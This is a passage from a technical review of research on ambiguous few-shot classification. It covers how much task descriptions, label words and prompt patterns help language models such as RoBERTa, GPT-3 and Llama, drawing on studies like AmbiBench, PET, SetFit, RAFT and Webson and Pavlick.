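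| Texts | Default feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Online comments | toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Sentence pairs | entailment | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Passages with questions | correct answer | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment. When sixteen examples fit both sentiment and the review's final punctuation mark perfectly, the instruction-tuned model followed sentiment on 99.1 per cent of texts. The result was close only when the alternative was the source of the review, where the base model followed sentiment just 56.1 per cent of the time.

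For sentence pairs and questions, the two models had opposite preferences. The base model tended to follow the shallower property, and did so 88.5 per cent of the time when that property was the text's genre. The instruction-tuned model usually followed the default feature, and Si and colleagues suggest this may be because its training had included similar tasks. On toxicity, both models stayed near 50 per cent, possibly because they had no preference or could not recognise toxic comments reliably.

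### Four ways to steer a model towards the less usual rule

Si and colleagues then changed the prompt in four ways to make the model follow a chosen rule, applying each change separately:

- **Instruction.** A few sentences before the demonstrations name the property and the meaning of 1 and 0.
- **Label words.** Meaningful words replace the numbers, such as "short" and "long". For most of the alternative rules a brief question such as "Length?" comes before the label.
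- **Explanations.** Each demonstration includes a sentence such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", followed by the answer.
- **Disambiguating examples.** Eight of the 16 demonstrations are replaced with texts on which the rules disagree, labelled by the intended rule.

The next table gives the average share of answers that followed the alternative rule when it was intended, and the change in percentage points from the unmodified prompt.

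| Change to the prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | 44.5% (−2.4) | 54.7% (+24.2) |
| Label words | 62.5% (+15.6) | 54.9% (+24.4) |
| Explanations | 61.2% (+14.3) | 64.3% (+33.8) |
| Disambiguating examples | 65.5% (+18.6) | 51.6% (+21.1) |

An instruction that plainly stated the task made the base model slightly worse. This fits the AmbiBench results, where davinci also failed to make use of such an instruction. The instruction-tuned model made a large gain of 24.2 points, but this only raised it from 30.5 to 54.7 per cent. Even with the instruction, it still followed the other rule on 45 per cent of the texts on average.

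Explanations worked best for this model. They repeat the relevant property in every demonstration and apply it to the text, whereas the instruction mentions it once, at the top. The brief questions in the label-word condition work similarly. Both the explanations and the questions are task descriptions in another form, so comparing these remedies is partly a comparison of where in the prompt a description appears and how often.

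The result for disambiguating examples is the hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian account. If one label in 20 is wrong, as assumed earlier, eight such examples should multiply the odds of the intended rule by about 17 billion (19⁸), but the instruction-tuned model followed that rule on only 51.6 per cent of texts. When the alternative was final punctuation, eight reviews that contradicted the sentiment rule raised the score from 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, and that a model may not use all the information in its examples.

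Steering the model towards the default feature was easier. The instruction-tuned model started at 59.1 per cent for that feature, excluding sentiment, which had hardly any room to improve. Adding an instruction raised this by 12.2 points, more than any other remedy.

### Where an instruction worked and where it failed

The average of 54.7 per cent combines near-perfect success with complete failure. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned model:

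| Texts | Intended rule | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | source (IMDb or Yelp) | 7.6% | 98.9% |
| Reviews | contains a word in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% |
| Reviews | length | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Reviews | final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Online comments | length | 54.1% | 80.4% |
| Sentence pairs | genre | 34.1% | 75.8% |
| Sentence pairs | word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% |
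| Passages with questions | question word ("is/was" or "do/does/did") | 20.3% | 16.5% |

Two of the tests use a length rule, with almost identical instructions that set the limit at 40 words. The model followed the rule on 80.4 per cent of comments but on only 18.9 per cent of reviews, where the other possible rule was sentiment. Measured in odds, however, the instruction had more effect on reviews. It raised the odds of following the length rule from about 1:70 to about 1:4 for reviews, and from roughly even to 4:1 for comments. (These odds are based on shares of answers, not the model's own probabilities, so the comparison with Bayes' rule is loose.) A low score after an instruction can therefore result from a strong initial preference for the other rule, even if the instruction had a large effect.

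Genre and word overlap were tested on the same texts and had similar starting scores. Genre is whether a sentence pair comes from government documents or from fiction or telephone conversations, and overlap is whether all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Adding the instruction raised the score for genre by about 42 points but lowered the score for overlap by 3.8. The competing rule was entailment both times, so the difference probably lies in the properties themselves. Si and colleagues suspect that overlap is harder for models to recognise, and they report that it was generally difficult to steer models towards properties unrelated to meaning.

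For question words, the instruction at the top of the prompt failed. But the model followed the same rule on 99.9 per cent of texts when the labels were "be" and "do" and a shorter description, "Question word?", came just before each one. Difficulty recognising the question word therefore cannot explain the failure.

The wording of some instructions may have contributed. In the one for length, the question is whether a review is longer than 40 words, but the label 1 goes to the shorter ones, which could confuse a careful human reader. Otherwise, the alternative rules were easy to describe, because most are properties that a short program can check. Toxicity is more like the concepts people usually need a classifier for, and its instruction had to list insults, threats, identity attacks and so on. That instruction raised the instruction-tuned model's score for toxicity from 45.9 to 60.1 per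 cent, while instructions for the alternative rules raised its average score for those rules on the same comments from 54.1 to 77.0 per cent. Disagreement among the people who labelled the comments may account for part of the difference, but vaguer concepts probably also gain less from a short description.

### A single decisive example

Half of the demonstrations in these prompts were disambiguating examples. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used only one such example in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*. In one of their tasks, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "h h" becomes "h h h h", so both "add two letters" and "double the letters" fit. A single example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. Other tasks use short phrases, where the label may depend on the verb ("like" or "love") or on the object (a city or an animal).

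Ye and colleagues used six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They first fine-tuned each model on each task to make sure it could use the decisive example. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy on the ambiguous tasks was between 85.5 and 100 per cent. A model can therefore base its answer on one example out of ten, but these models were fine-tuned for it, as davinci was in AmbiBench.

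When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example, the smallest Gemma model always went by the verb and never by the object. In two other tasks it followed one rule about 98 per cent of the time, and in the letter task it chose doubling about twice as often as adding. Each rule was correct in half of the test prompts, so a learner that relied on its default rule would have been wrong in the other half. These figures may exaggerate the preference, since a slight leaning is enough to determine every answer when the examples are completely uninformative.

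The defaults also made it harder to tell which example had mattered. The study's main purpose was to test methods that trace a model's answer back to parts of its input. The simplest method deletes one example at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. If the correct rule is also the default, deleting the decisive example changes little, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. In the three tasks with near-total defaults, this method ranked the decisive example first only 50 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in the letter task. Defaults do not explain all the failures, since the method succeeded only 51 per cent of the time in a task about adjectives and title case, where the default was about as strong as in the letter task.

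No prompt in this study contained a task description, so the study measures only how examples settle a task. In practice, a correct answer may come from the evidence in the prompt or from the model's default, which happened to be right, and reading the prompt will often not show which.

### What is known about newer models

OpenAI withdrew davinci and its instruction-tuned successors in January 2024, so nobody can rerun the original tests, and nobody appears to have directly repeated AmbiBench or Si and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models would very probably follow a one-line instruction about exclamation marks. It is less certain whether they still have strong defaults when the prompt contains no description, and a bigger model's default will not necessarily match the task that seems obvious to the user.

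Tong and colleagues ran the closest recent test, on two Qwen models, and found that ambiguous demonstrations remain a problem. They changed only the demonstrations in the prompt, so the test cannot show how much adding a task description would have helped.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares a language model with people and with Bayesian models that learn rules from examples. On rules built from "and", "or" and "not", the language model classified as well as people did. The rules it stated were wordier than the best Bayesian ones but explained the examples equally well, and they were highly consistent with its own classifications. This improves clearly on the models in AmbiBench, which could often do a task without being able to name the feature. The paper also suggests that people may find some rules hard to learn because they assume nobody would set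 such a task, for example one in which an object's label depends on whether it has the same colour as all the other objects of its shape. A similar assumption about what people normally ask for could also explain the preference for sentiment over punctuation.

Unlike Ye and colleagues' prompts, where the intended rule fits every example, those in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) include one corrupted example among demonstrations that otherwise show a clear rule, such as addition. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states found traces of both the correct and the misleading rule in its intermediate layers. The model could still fail to choose the correct one, so a wrong answer in such a case does not mean that it missed the intended rule.

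Researchers have also extended the design beyond classification. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* includes translation prompts in which the answers are correct in both Japanese and Chinese, such as "大学" for "university", and capitalisation prompts with pairs such as "Jupiter: Jupiter". *Ambig-DS* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that carry out whole data-science projects. It tests five models on 112 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fully specified and the other has a prompt that leaves open what to predict or how to measure success. The two versions correspond to AmbiBench's informative and redacted instructions, but a task takes about an hour on average, and an agent that misreads it may build a working model for the wrong target.

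## Training experiments: the same examples with and without a description

AmbiBench and the tests by Si and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous examples. People who need a classifier usually label whatever texts they have, and they want to know how much a description adds to those. From 2020 to 2023, several groups measured this by training the same model on the same examples with and without some wording about the task. The wording could raise accuracy by settling an ambiguity, but it could also do so for other reasons.

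### How pattern-exploiting training works

Schick and Schütze introduced pattern-exploiting training (PET) in the paper with the three reviews. PET adds a short task description to the fine-tuning of a masked language model, a network pretrained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. For each task, the user writes a pattern, which turns each input text into a passage with one gap, and a verbalizer, which assigns a word to each label.

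One of the tasks was to predict the number of stars a customer gave a restaurant on the review site Yelp. Schick and Schütze wrote four patterns for it:

- It was ___. [review]
- Just ___! [review]
- [review] All in all, it was ___.
- [review] In summary, the restaurant is ___.

The verbalizer for all four is "terrible" for one star, then "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". Applied to the review "Pizza was average. Not worth the price.", the third pattern adds "All in all, it was ___." at the end. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the gap. PET keeps the scores of the five label words and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

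q(label | text) = e^s(label) / Σ e^s(label′)

Here s(label) is the score of that label's word, and the sum runs over all five labels. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Stars | Label word | Score | Probability | After dividing the scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrible | 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | bad | 3 | 64% | 43% |
| 3 | okay | 2 | 23% | 26% |
| 4 | good | 0 | 3% | 10% |
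| 5 | great | −1 | 1% | 6% |

The model's best guess is two stars. If the customer actually gave three, the loss for this review is −ln 0.23, or about 1.45, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score of "okay" relative to the other words. A model that trains on only a few texts can lose much of its general knowledge of language, so PET mixes in some ordinary gap-filling practice on unlabelled reviews. The full loss is

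L = (1 − α) × L_classification + α × L_gap-filling

with α = 0.0001, a small value because the gap-filling loss is usually much the larger of the two.

With so few labels, the user cannot find out which pattern works best. PET therefore trains separate models for each pattern and uses all of them to label unlabelled texts, 10,000 per class in these experiments. For each text, it averages the models' scores, giving more weight to patterns that were more accurate on the labelled examples before training. It then divides the averages by 2 and applies softmax again. The division spreads the probability more evenly, as in the last column of the table. The result is called a soft label. Finally, PET trains an ordinary classifier with numbered classes on the soft-labelled texts. This classifier never receives a pattern, so the description affects it only through the soft labels.

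In the iterative version, iPET, the models also train on one another's labels. For each model, a random quarter of the other models labels a new training set, made up mostly of texts they label with high confidence. A new generation of models then trains on these sets, which grow fivefold with each generation until they contain at least 1,000 texts. The process can start with no labelled examples, because an untrained model can already predict labels when given a pattern and label words.

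These patterns contain much less information than the sentence about prices. For news articles, most of them add only punctuation and a gap, so nearly all the description of the task comes from the label words "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech". For pairs of sentences, the pattern is the first sentence, a question mark, the gap and the second sentence. PET therefore mainly tests how much meaningful label names help when they are put in a suitable place, and provides little evidence about how much a full definition would help.

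### Results with 0 to 1,000 labelled examples

Schick and Schütze tested PET on four English tasks with RoBERTa-large, a masked language model with 355 million parameters. One was the restaurant ratings task. The others were sorting news articles into four topics, sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the MNLI dataset). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

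| Labelled examples | Method | Ratings | News | Questions | Inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | patterns without training, average | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 0 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 100 | ordinary fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
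| 1,000 | ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning performed at chance on all four tasks, while PET was already close to its best score on news. By 1,000 examples, the gap between them had disappeared on news and shrunk to about two points on ratings and questions, but it was still 12 points on inference.

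With no labelled examples, iPET reached 87.5 per cent on news, the same as PET with ten labelled examples and slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000. The label words, patterns and unlabelled articles were evidently enough to specify this task. But because this run used no labelled examples, it cannot show that a description helps a learner choose between rules that fit the same examples.

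On the inference task, the gap between training with and without a description grew from 8 points with ten examples to 27 with a hundred. If descriptions helped mainly by eliminating wrong rules, the gap should be largest with few examples, when most rules still fit, as it was on the other three tasks. On inference, the description seems to have helped the model learn from the labels, since it did little by itself.

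### Converting the gain into a number of examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tested the pattern, the central technique in PET, separately from the others. They trained RoBERTa-large with one pattern at a time, without unlabelled text or averaging across models, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning. The training sets ranged from ten examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in total.

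Plotting accuracy against the number of examples gives one curve for each method. At any accuracy, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of extra examples that the model without a pattern needs to catch up. Le Scao and Rush averaged this distance over the range of accuracies that both curves reach, from a₁ to a₂:

advantage = 1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_ordinary(a) − n_prompt(a)] da

Suppose the model with a pattern reaches 60 per cent accuracy with 50 examples and 70 per cent with 150, while the model without one needs 250 and 550. The differences are 200 and 400 examples, so if both curves are straight between those points, the pattern is worth 300 examples on average.

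In a control experiment, the pattern stayed the same but random first names replaced label words such as "yes" and "no", so the model had to learn from the examples what each name stood for.

| Task | Advantage with real label words | Advantage with first names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (inference) | 282 | −122 |
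| CB (inference) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | −424 | −70 |

Using a prompt was also worth 280 to 390 labelled examples on three other tasks, though for two of them the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. On WiC, the prompt made performance worse.

With first names as label words, models kept 96 per cent of the gain on MNLI but lost all or most of it on RTE and CB. The meaning of the label words can therefore explain very little of the MNLI figure. Le Scao and Rush suggest that a model adapts to arbitrary label words once it has enough training data. MNLI has 392,702 examples and CB only 250. The average for MNLI includes accuracies that models reach only with thousands of examples, so the figure of 3,500 is not really a few-shot result. On CB, where models had little chance to learn the names, meaningful label words accounted for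 most of the benefit.

### Other explanations for the gain

Unlike PET, ordinary fine-tuning has to train a new output layer from the examples. The scores with ten examples suggest that this difference was decisive. On news, which has four equally common topics, ordinary fine-tuning scored 25.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over the three runs. A classifier that gives every article the same label would score exactly 25 per cent, and it would also get most of its own training examples wrong. The fine-tuned model almost certainly learned no rule, whereas a learner misled by ambiguity would have learned a wrong rule that fits the examples.

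The failure also disappears quickly without a description. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in the ordinary way on the same news task, using eight examples per topic, 32 in all, and it reached 81.7 per cent. The contrast between 25.0 and 87.5 per cent is therefore poor evidence that a description resolves ambiguity.

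PET's unlabelled text is another possible cause, but Schick and Schütze ran several checks that make it unlikely to be the main one. With ten examples, models trained on a single pattern scored between 82.1 and 85.0 per cent on news before any soft labelling. Training the final classifier on soft labels improved on the combined models by only about one point on each task. On the restaurant reviews, they gave the ordinary model extra gap-filling practice on the unlabelled texts, and it improved but stayed clearly behind PET. They also used a smaller version of RoBERTa to compare PET with two methods that use unlabelled text but no description. The better of the two came within three points of PET on news but was 22 points behind on questions. Le Scao and Rush used no unlabelled text and still found a benefit on most tasks.

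The effect of the format is harder to rule out. The model filled gaps throughout pretraining, so any pattern with a gap may help it use what it learned, whatever the surrounding words mean. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that at least separates this effect from that of the output layer. They kept RoBERTa-large fixed and fitted a new, simple classifier to its internal representation of each text. One version used the plain text, and the other used the representation at the gap of a pattern. With 512 labelled examples, the pattern raised average accuracy from 87.2 to 90.1 per cent on 11 datasets and from 63.0 to 68.8 per cent on six others. Both versions had a newly fitted output layer, so the pattern helps for some other reason, which could be either its wording or the gap.

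None of these experiments checked whether a model follows a particular wrong rule without the description and the intended rule with it, which would be direct evidence that the description disambiguates the task. Checking this requires test texts on which the two rules disagree, as in AmbiBench, but these benchmarks draw their test texts from the same source as the training texts.

### Training without a written prompt

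In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) removed the wording to separate its effect from that of the gap. Their "null prompts" contain only the input text and a gap. The label words stay the same. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy with 16 training examples per label on the five tasks they scored by accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Null prompt | Hand-written prompt |
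|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 72.9 | 83.8 | 92.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 39.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Inference (RTE) | 54.5 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 51.0 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 58.2 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| Average | 55.2 | 65.1 | 69.8 |

On average the null prompt kept about two thirds of the gain, and it beat the hand-written prompt on QNLI. On RTE, however, the whole gain depended on the wording. The hand-written prompts came from earlier papers, whose authors may have tuned them on large validation sets. When Logan and colleagues wrote one prompt per task by intuition, the null prompts won on more tasks. They also combined null prompts with random label words, which left no description of the task. This combination still beat ordinary fine-tuning significantly on three of their eight tasks with RoBERTa and on five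 with ALBERT, another masked language model. Part of the benefit therefore comes from predicting a word in a gap.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied with a larger comparison of wordings. They wrote 23 patterns for each of three tasks (news, Yahoo questions and restaurant ratings) and trained on 10 or 100 examples. The patterns fell into four groups: null prompts, punctuation only, short prompts of up to about three words, and full questions followed by "Answer:" and the gap. Average accuracy rose from each group to the next for every task and training-set size, and the same order held for other models with very few exceptions. All the patterns for a task had a gap and used the same label words and output layer, so the difference must come from the wording.

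This is the best evidence from the PET experiments that the words themselves matter. It does not show that the model uses their meaning to choose a rule, because a question followed by "Answer:" may just be a more natural context for the gap the model fills. Testing fluent questions about the wrong task would distinguish the two explanations. The results may disagree with those of Logan and colleagues because the tasks differ. Schick and Schütze deliberately avoided the standard benchmarks that Logan and colleagues used, because they considered those benchmarks unlike real applications.

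SetFit, proposed by Tunstall and colleagues, learns from labelled examples without a prompt or label words. It starts with a sentence transformer, a network that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SetFit pairs up the labelled examples and trains the network to make the lists more similar when two texts share a label and less similar when they don't. Sixteen examples yield 120 pairs, which gives the network more to learn from. A simple classifier then learns to assign labels to the lists.

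With eight examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 on five datasets, compared with 43.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 58.3 for ADAPET, an extension of PET. With 64 per class, SetFit averaged 75.3 and ADAPET 73.8. SetFit uses no task description, so a large gain over ordinary fine-tuning does not require one.

But SetFit has a strong inductive bias of its own, since its network has already learned which texts people consider similar. That helps when the classes differ in overall meaning, but probably less when they differ in only one respect. On film reviews with five grades, SetFit scored 43.6 per cent with eight examples per class, and ADAPET scored 50.0. In the pizza case, SetFit would have no information about whether the labels referred to price or opinion.

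### Written instructions on real tasks

Benchmarks such as news-topic classification use categories that most people would guess from a few examples. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) instead assembled 11 tasks that people had a practical reason to do, including finding sentences about the harmful effects of drugs in medical reports, spotting potentially unfair clauses in terms of service, and sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types. Each task comes with 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and the instructions written for human labellers. Models are scored by F1, averaged over the classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

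Alex and colleagues tested the effect of a description directly on real tasks by comparing two GPT-3 prompts that both contained labelled examples. Replacing a generic heading with the task's own instructions raised average F1 by 0.04. Both prompts also listed the label names, so the names cannot explain the gain. The gain was modest, similar to the 0.03 from choosing the labelled examples most similar to the text being classified. The figure is rough because they measured it on the 50 training examples per task, leaving out one at a time. It also depends on how well GPT-3 could use an instruction. With instructions but no examples, GPT-3 scored 0.292, less than the 0.331 for always choosing the most common class.

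Other groups then submitted their own systems. Schick and Schütze turned each task's instructions into questions for PET, and for two-class tasks they used patterns with and without the full instructions. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights in a model already trained on many written tasks. T-Few used RAFT's standard prompts and was the first system to beat the human baseline, set by non-experts with the same instructions and examples.

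Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, tried to remove the need for a person to write the prompt. Their system, AuT-Few, searches a collection of existing prompts for ones written for similar tasks, such as a prompt about paraphrases for a task about inference. It then generates candidate label words from the labelled examples and chooses among them by testing each set on examples held back from training. They also ran the same model with RAFT's hand-written prompts.

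| System | Wording about the task | Average F1 on RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | shortened instructions | 0.627 |
| PET | questions based on the instructions | 0.696 |
| SetFit (RoBERTa version) | none | 0.713 |
| Non-expert people | full instructions | 0.735 |
| AuT-Few | borrowed prompts, generated label words | 0.747 |
| T-Few | RAFT's standard prompts | 0.758 |
| AuT-Few with hand-written prompts | RAFT's prompts | 0.773 |

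SetFit uses no task description and still ranks above PET, so a system can do well on real tasks without one. But the systems use different models, from 235 million parameters for PET to 175 billion for GPT-3, so their ranking does not measure the value of a description. RAFT's test labels are hidden, and Schick and Schütze could not investigate how much PET's questions contributed. PET scored 0.483 on finding hateful tweets, a task with detailed instructions, compared with a human baseline of 0.722.

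Only the two AuT-Few rows use the same model, and there the hand-written prompts scored 0.026 higher than the automatic ones. On average rank across tasks, however, the automatic version did better than both T-Few and the version with hand-written prompts. Its average score was slightly lower than T-Few's, which Aly and colleagues attribute largely to the hateful tweets, for which the automatic procedure had picked poor label words.

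Aly and colleagues also changed one part of the prompt at a time on 12 other datasets, with 32 examples per class. Average scores were 62.8 with no template, 62.9 with random words, 64.0 with a general phrase that did not mention the task, and 64.2 with a hand-written template. Describing the specific task thus raised the average by only 0.2 points over a general phrase. But templates had a strong effect on some datasets and almost none on others.

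Label words mattered more than templates in these tests, but not on every task. For customer reviews, AuT-Few selected "mp3player" and "ipod" as label words for positive and negative opinions, and it still classified 92.5 per cent of reviews correctly. With 64 labelled reviews and such a familiar distinction, the model could learn the task despite a meaningless description.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

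The original result still holds for the original kind of model. When Uddin and colleagues repeated the comparison on RoBERTa-large in 2026, fine-tuning with a pattern beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 5.8 points on 11 datasets with 16 labels per class. The lead shrank to 0.6 points with 512 labels in total and 0.4 with 8,192. Research on methods without descriptions has also continued. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (September 2026) reports that SetFit did better than LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, on customer queries with 77 and 150 categories at every training-set size from two to ten examples per class.

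Most current systems, however, receive a description in the prompt as a matter of course. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested what it adds to a prompt with two examples per class. They averaged over ten wordings of each prompt. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, produced these results:

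| Task | Examples only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 58.1% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| News topics | 78.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

Most of the instruction's large apparent benefit on film reviews came from the scoring method. Pecher and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained exactly one of the possible labels. When they instead compared the probabilities of the label words, the prompt containing only examples reached 95.1 per cent on film reviews. The model could identify the task from the examples, but it often failed to give its answer in a form that could be counted. On news, the instruction lowered the score, and they suggest that the dataset or the models may be the cause.

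Many recent studies instead keep the description and vary the number of examples. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), adding three examples to a question that already named the possible answers mostly failed to help five Llama models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) gave five models zero to eight examples for sorting news and found no steady improvement. The results in *TextReasoningBench* (2026) depend more on the task. Four examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, by 10 points on detecting sarcasm but lowered it by 4 points on sorting questions by type. Larger models gained less. Readers disagree about what counts as sarcasm, so the examples may have shown the model how the annotators defined it.

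The broadest recent test is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a model that receives a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. The questions contained the papers' own label definitions but no labelled examples. Jev equalled or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. On the 38 test sets where the original method had trained on the paper's labelled data, Jev equalled or beat it on only four.

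Šuppa and Kopčan judged that when Jev fell short, the most common cause was a convention that the annotators followed but the label name did not state. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. This ambiguity was the opposite of the one in the pizza case, because the description fitted more than one rule and the labelled examples could show which was meant.

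Adding 500 labelled examples, along with a validation set, closed much of the gap on the 13 configurations tested further. An automatic search used the labels to rewrite the questions and combine their answers, which closed a median of 72 per cent of the gap without changing Jev's weights. Fine-tuning ordinary encoders such as RoBERTa on the same labels closed 59 per cent, and fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter language model with LoRA closed 97 per cent.

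Some of the rewritten questions stated the annotators' conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan copied 65 sentences stating these conventions into the original questions, which raised the score by 2.5 points, so stating a convention helps. The full set of rewritten questions raised it by 14.4 points. Deleting the 65 sentences from the rewritten questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

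## Tests with wrong, irrelevant or swapped descriptions

If a model uses the meaning of a task description, a wrong description should change its answers. Suppose somebody replaces the sentence about prices with "The task is to identify whether the opinion is negative". The model's answer for the review of the superb, cheap noodles should then change from B to A. The answer for the average-pizza review is B under either description, so that review can't show which description the model followed.

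An answer that stays the same when the description changes is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the description, or it may have given more weight to labelled examples that contradicted it, as an ideal Bayesian learner would with enough evidence. Leaving out the labelled examples removes the second possibility, but the model can still use the label names as clues to the task.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

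The first well-known test of this kind, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), used models from 2019 to 2021. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the main comparison, they kept "yes" and "no" as the answer words and varied only the text around the two sentences.

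| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | none |

They trained several models on 4 to 256 labelled examples and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. Irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones for every model and every number of examples. Misleading templates had less consistent effects. Some models did better with moderately misleading templates and others with extremely misleading ones, but each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds. Models usually did far worse with null templates than with any other kind, so they needed some text around the sentences,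 even if it was irrelevant.

The results for misleading templates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labelled examples contradicted the instruction. In one set of 30 training examples that Webson and Pavlick checked by hand, the second sentence followed from the first in 17 pairs but paraphrased it in only one. A good learner should abandon the paraphrase question after seeing these labels. The results for irrelevant templates are harder to dismiss, because a learner that understood the instructive question should have needed fewer examples than one given only a cooking tip.

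With no labelled examples, most of the models barely beat chance with any template. The exceptions were in the T0 family, which had been instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of them for inference. The 3-billion-parameter version did as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, the 11-billion-parameter version with the most training data, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of template, and it still did surprisingly well with some of the misleading ones. More varied instruction tuning may have helped, but larger size alone did not, since GPT-3 and much smaller models showed the same pattern.

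### Which parts of a definition matter

Deleting part of a description is a milder test than replacing it. In *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023), Yin, Vig and colleagues sorted the sentences of several hundred task definitions into eight types, such as descriptions of the input, lists of possible labels, and definitions of those labels. They deleted one or more types throughout the data, retrained the models, and tested them on tasks not used in training. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations. The table gives the scores on classification tasks, measured by overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

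| Definition in the prompt | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Without label definitions | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without the list of labels | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Without label definitions or list | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Complete, with the words in random order | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
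| Only the task's type, subject area and list of labels | 59.3 | 73.4 |

Without any information about the labels, the rest of the definition barely helped the models. Removing the definitions of individual labels lowered the larger model's score by 9.5 points and the smaller model's by 2.8. These definitions helped most when the models had been trained on the same label names. Removing the definitions then lowered scores by 13.2 points on average, probably because a name such as "Yes" means different things in different tasks. When the names were new, the list of labels mattered more.

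The last row of the table shows that T5-XL scored higher with a short form giving the type of task, its subject and its labels than with the full definition. Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes phrases whenever the deletion does not lower the score. It removed about 60 per cent of the words, and T5-XL's score rose by about 3 points. The models evidently used a few informative phrases, and much of the remaining text did not help.

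### Definitions under the wrong names

Later studies replaced the arbitrary misleading sentence with a controlled swap. Suppose a codebook has J categories, each with a label name ℓⱼ and a definition dⱼ. The researcher chooses a random rearrangement π in which π(j) ≠ j for every category, and prints each definition dⱼ under the name ℓ_π(j). For a text that human annotators placed in category j, there are three kinds of valid answer:

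- ℓ_π(j) follows the definition as printed;
- ℓⱼ keeps the original label;
- any other name in the codebook follows neither.

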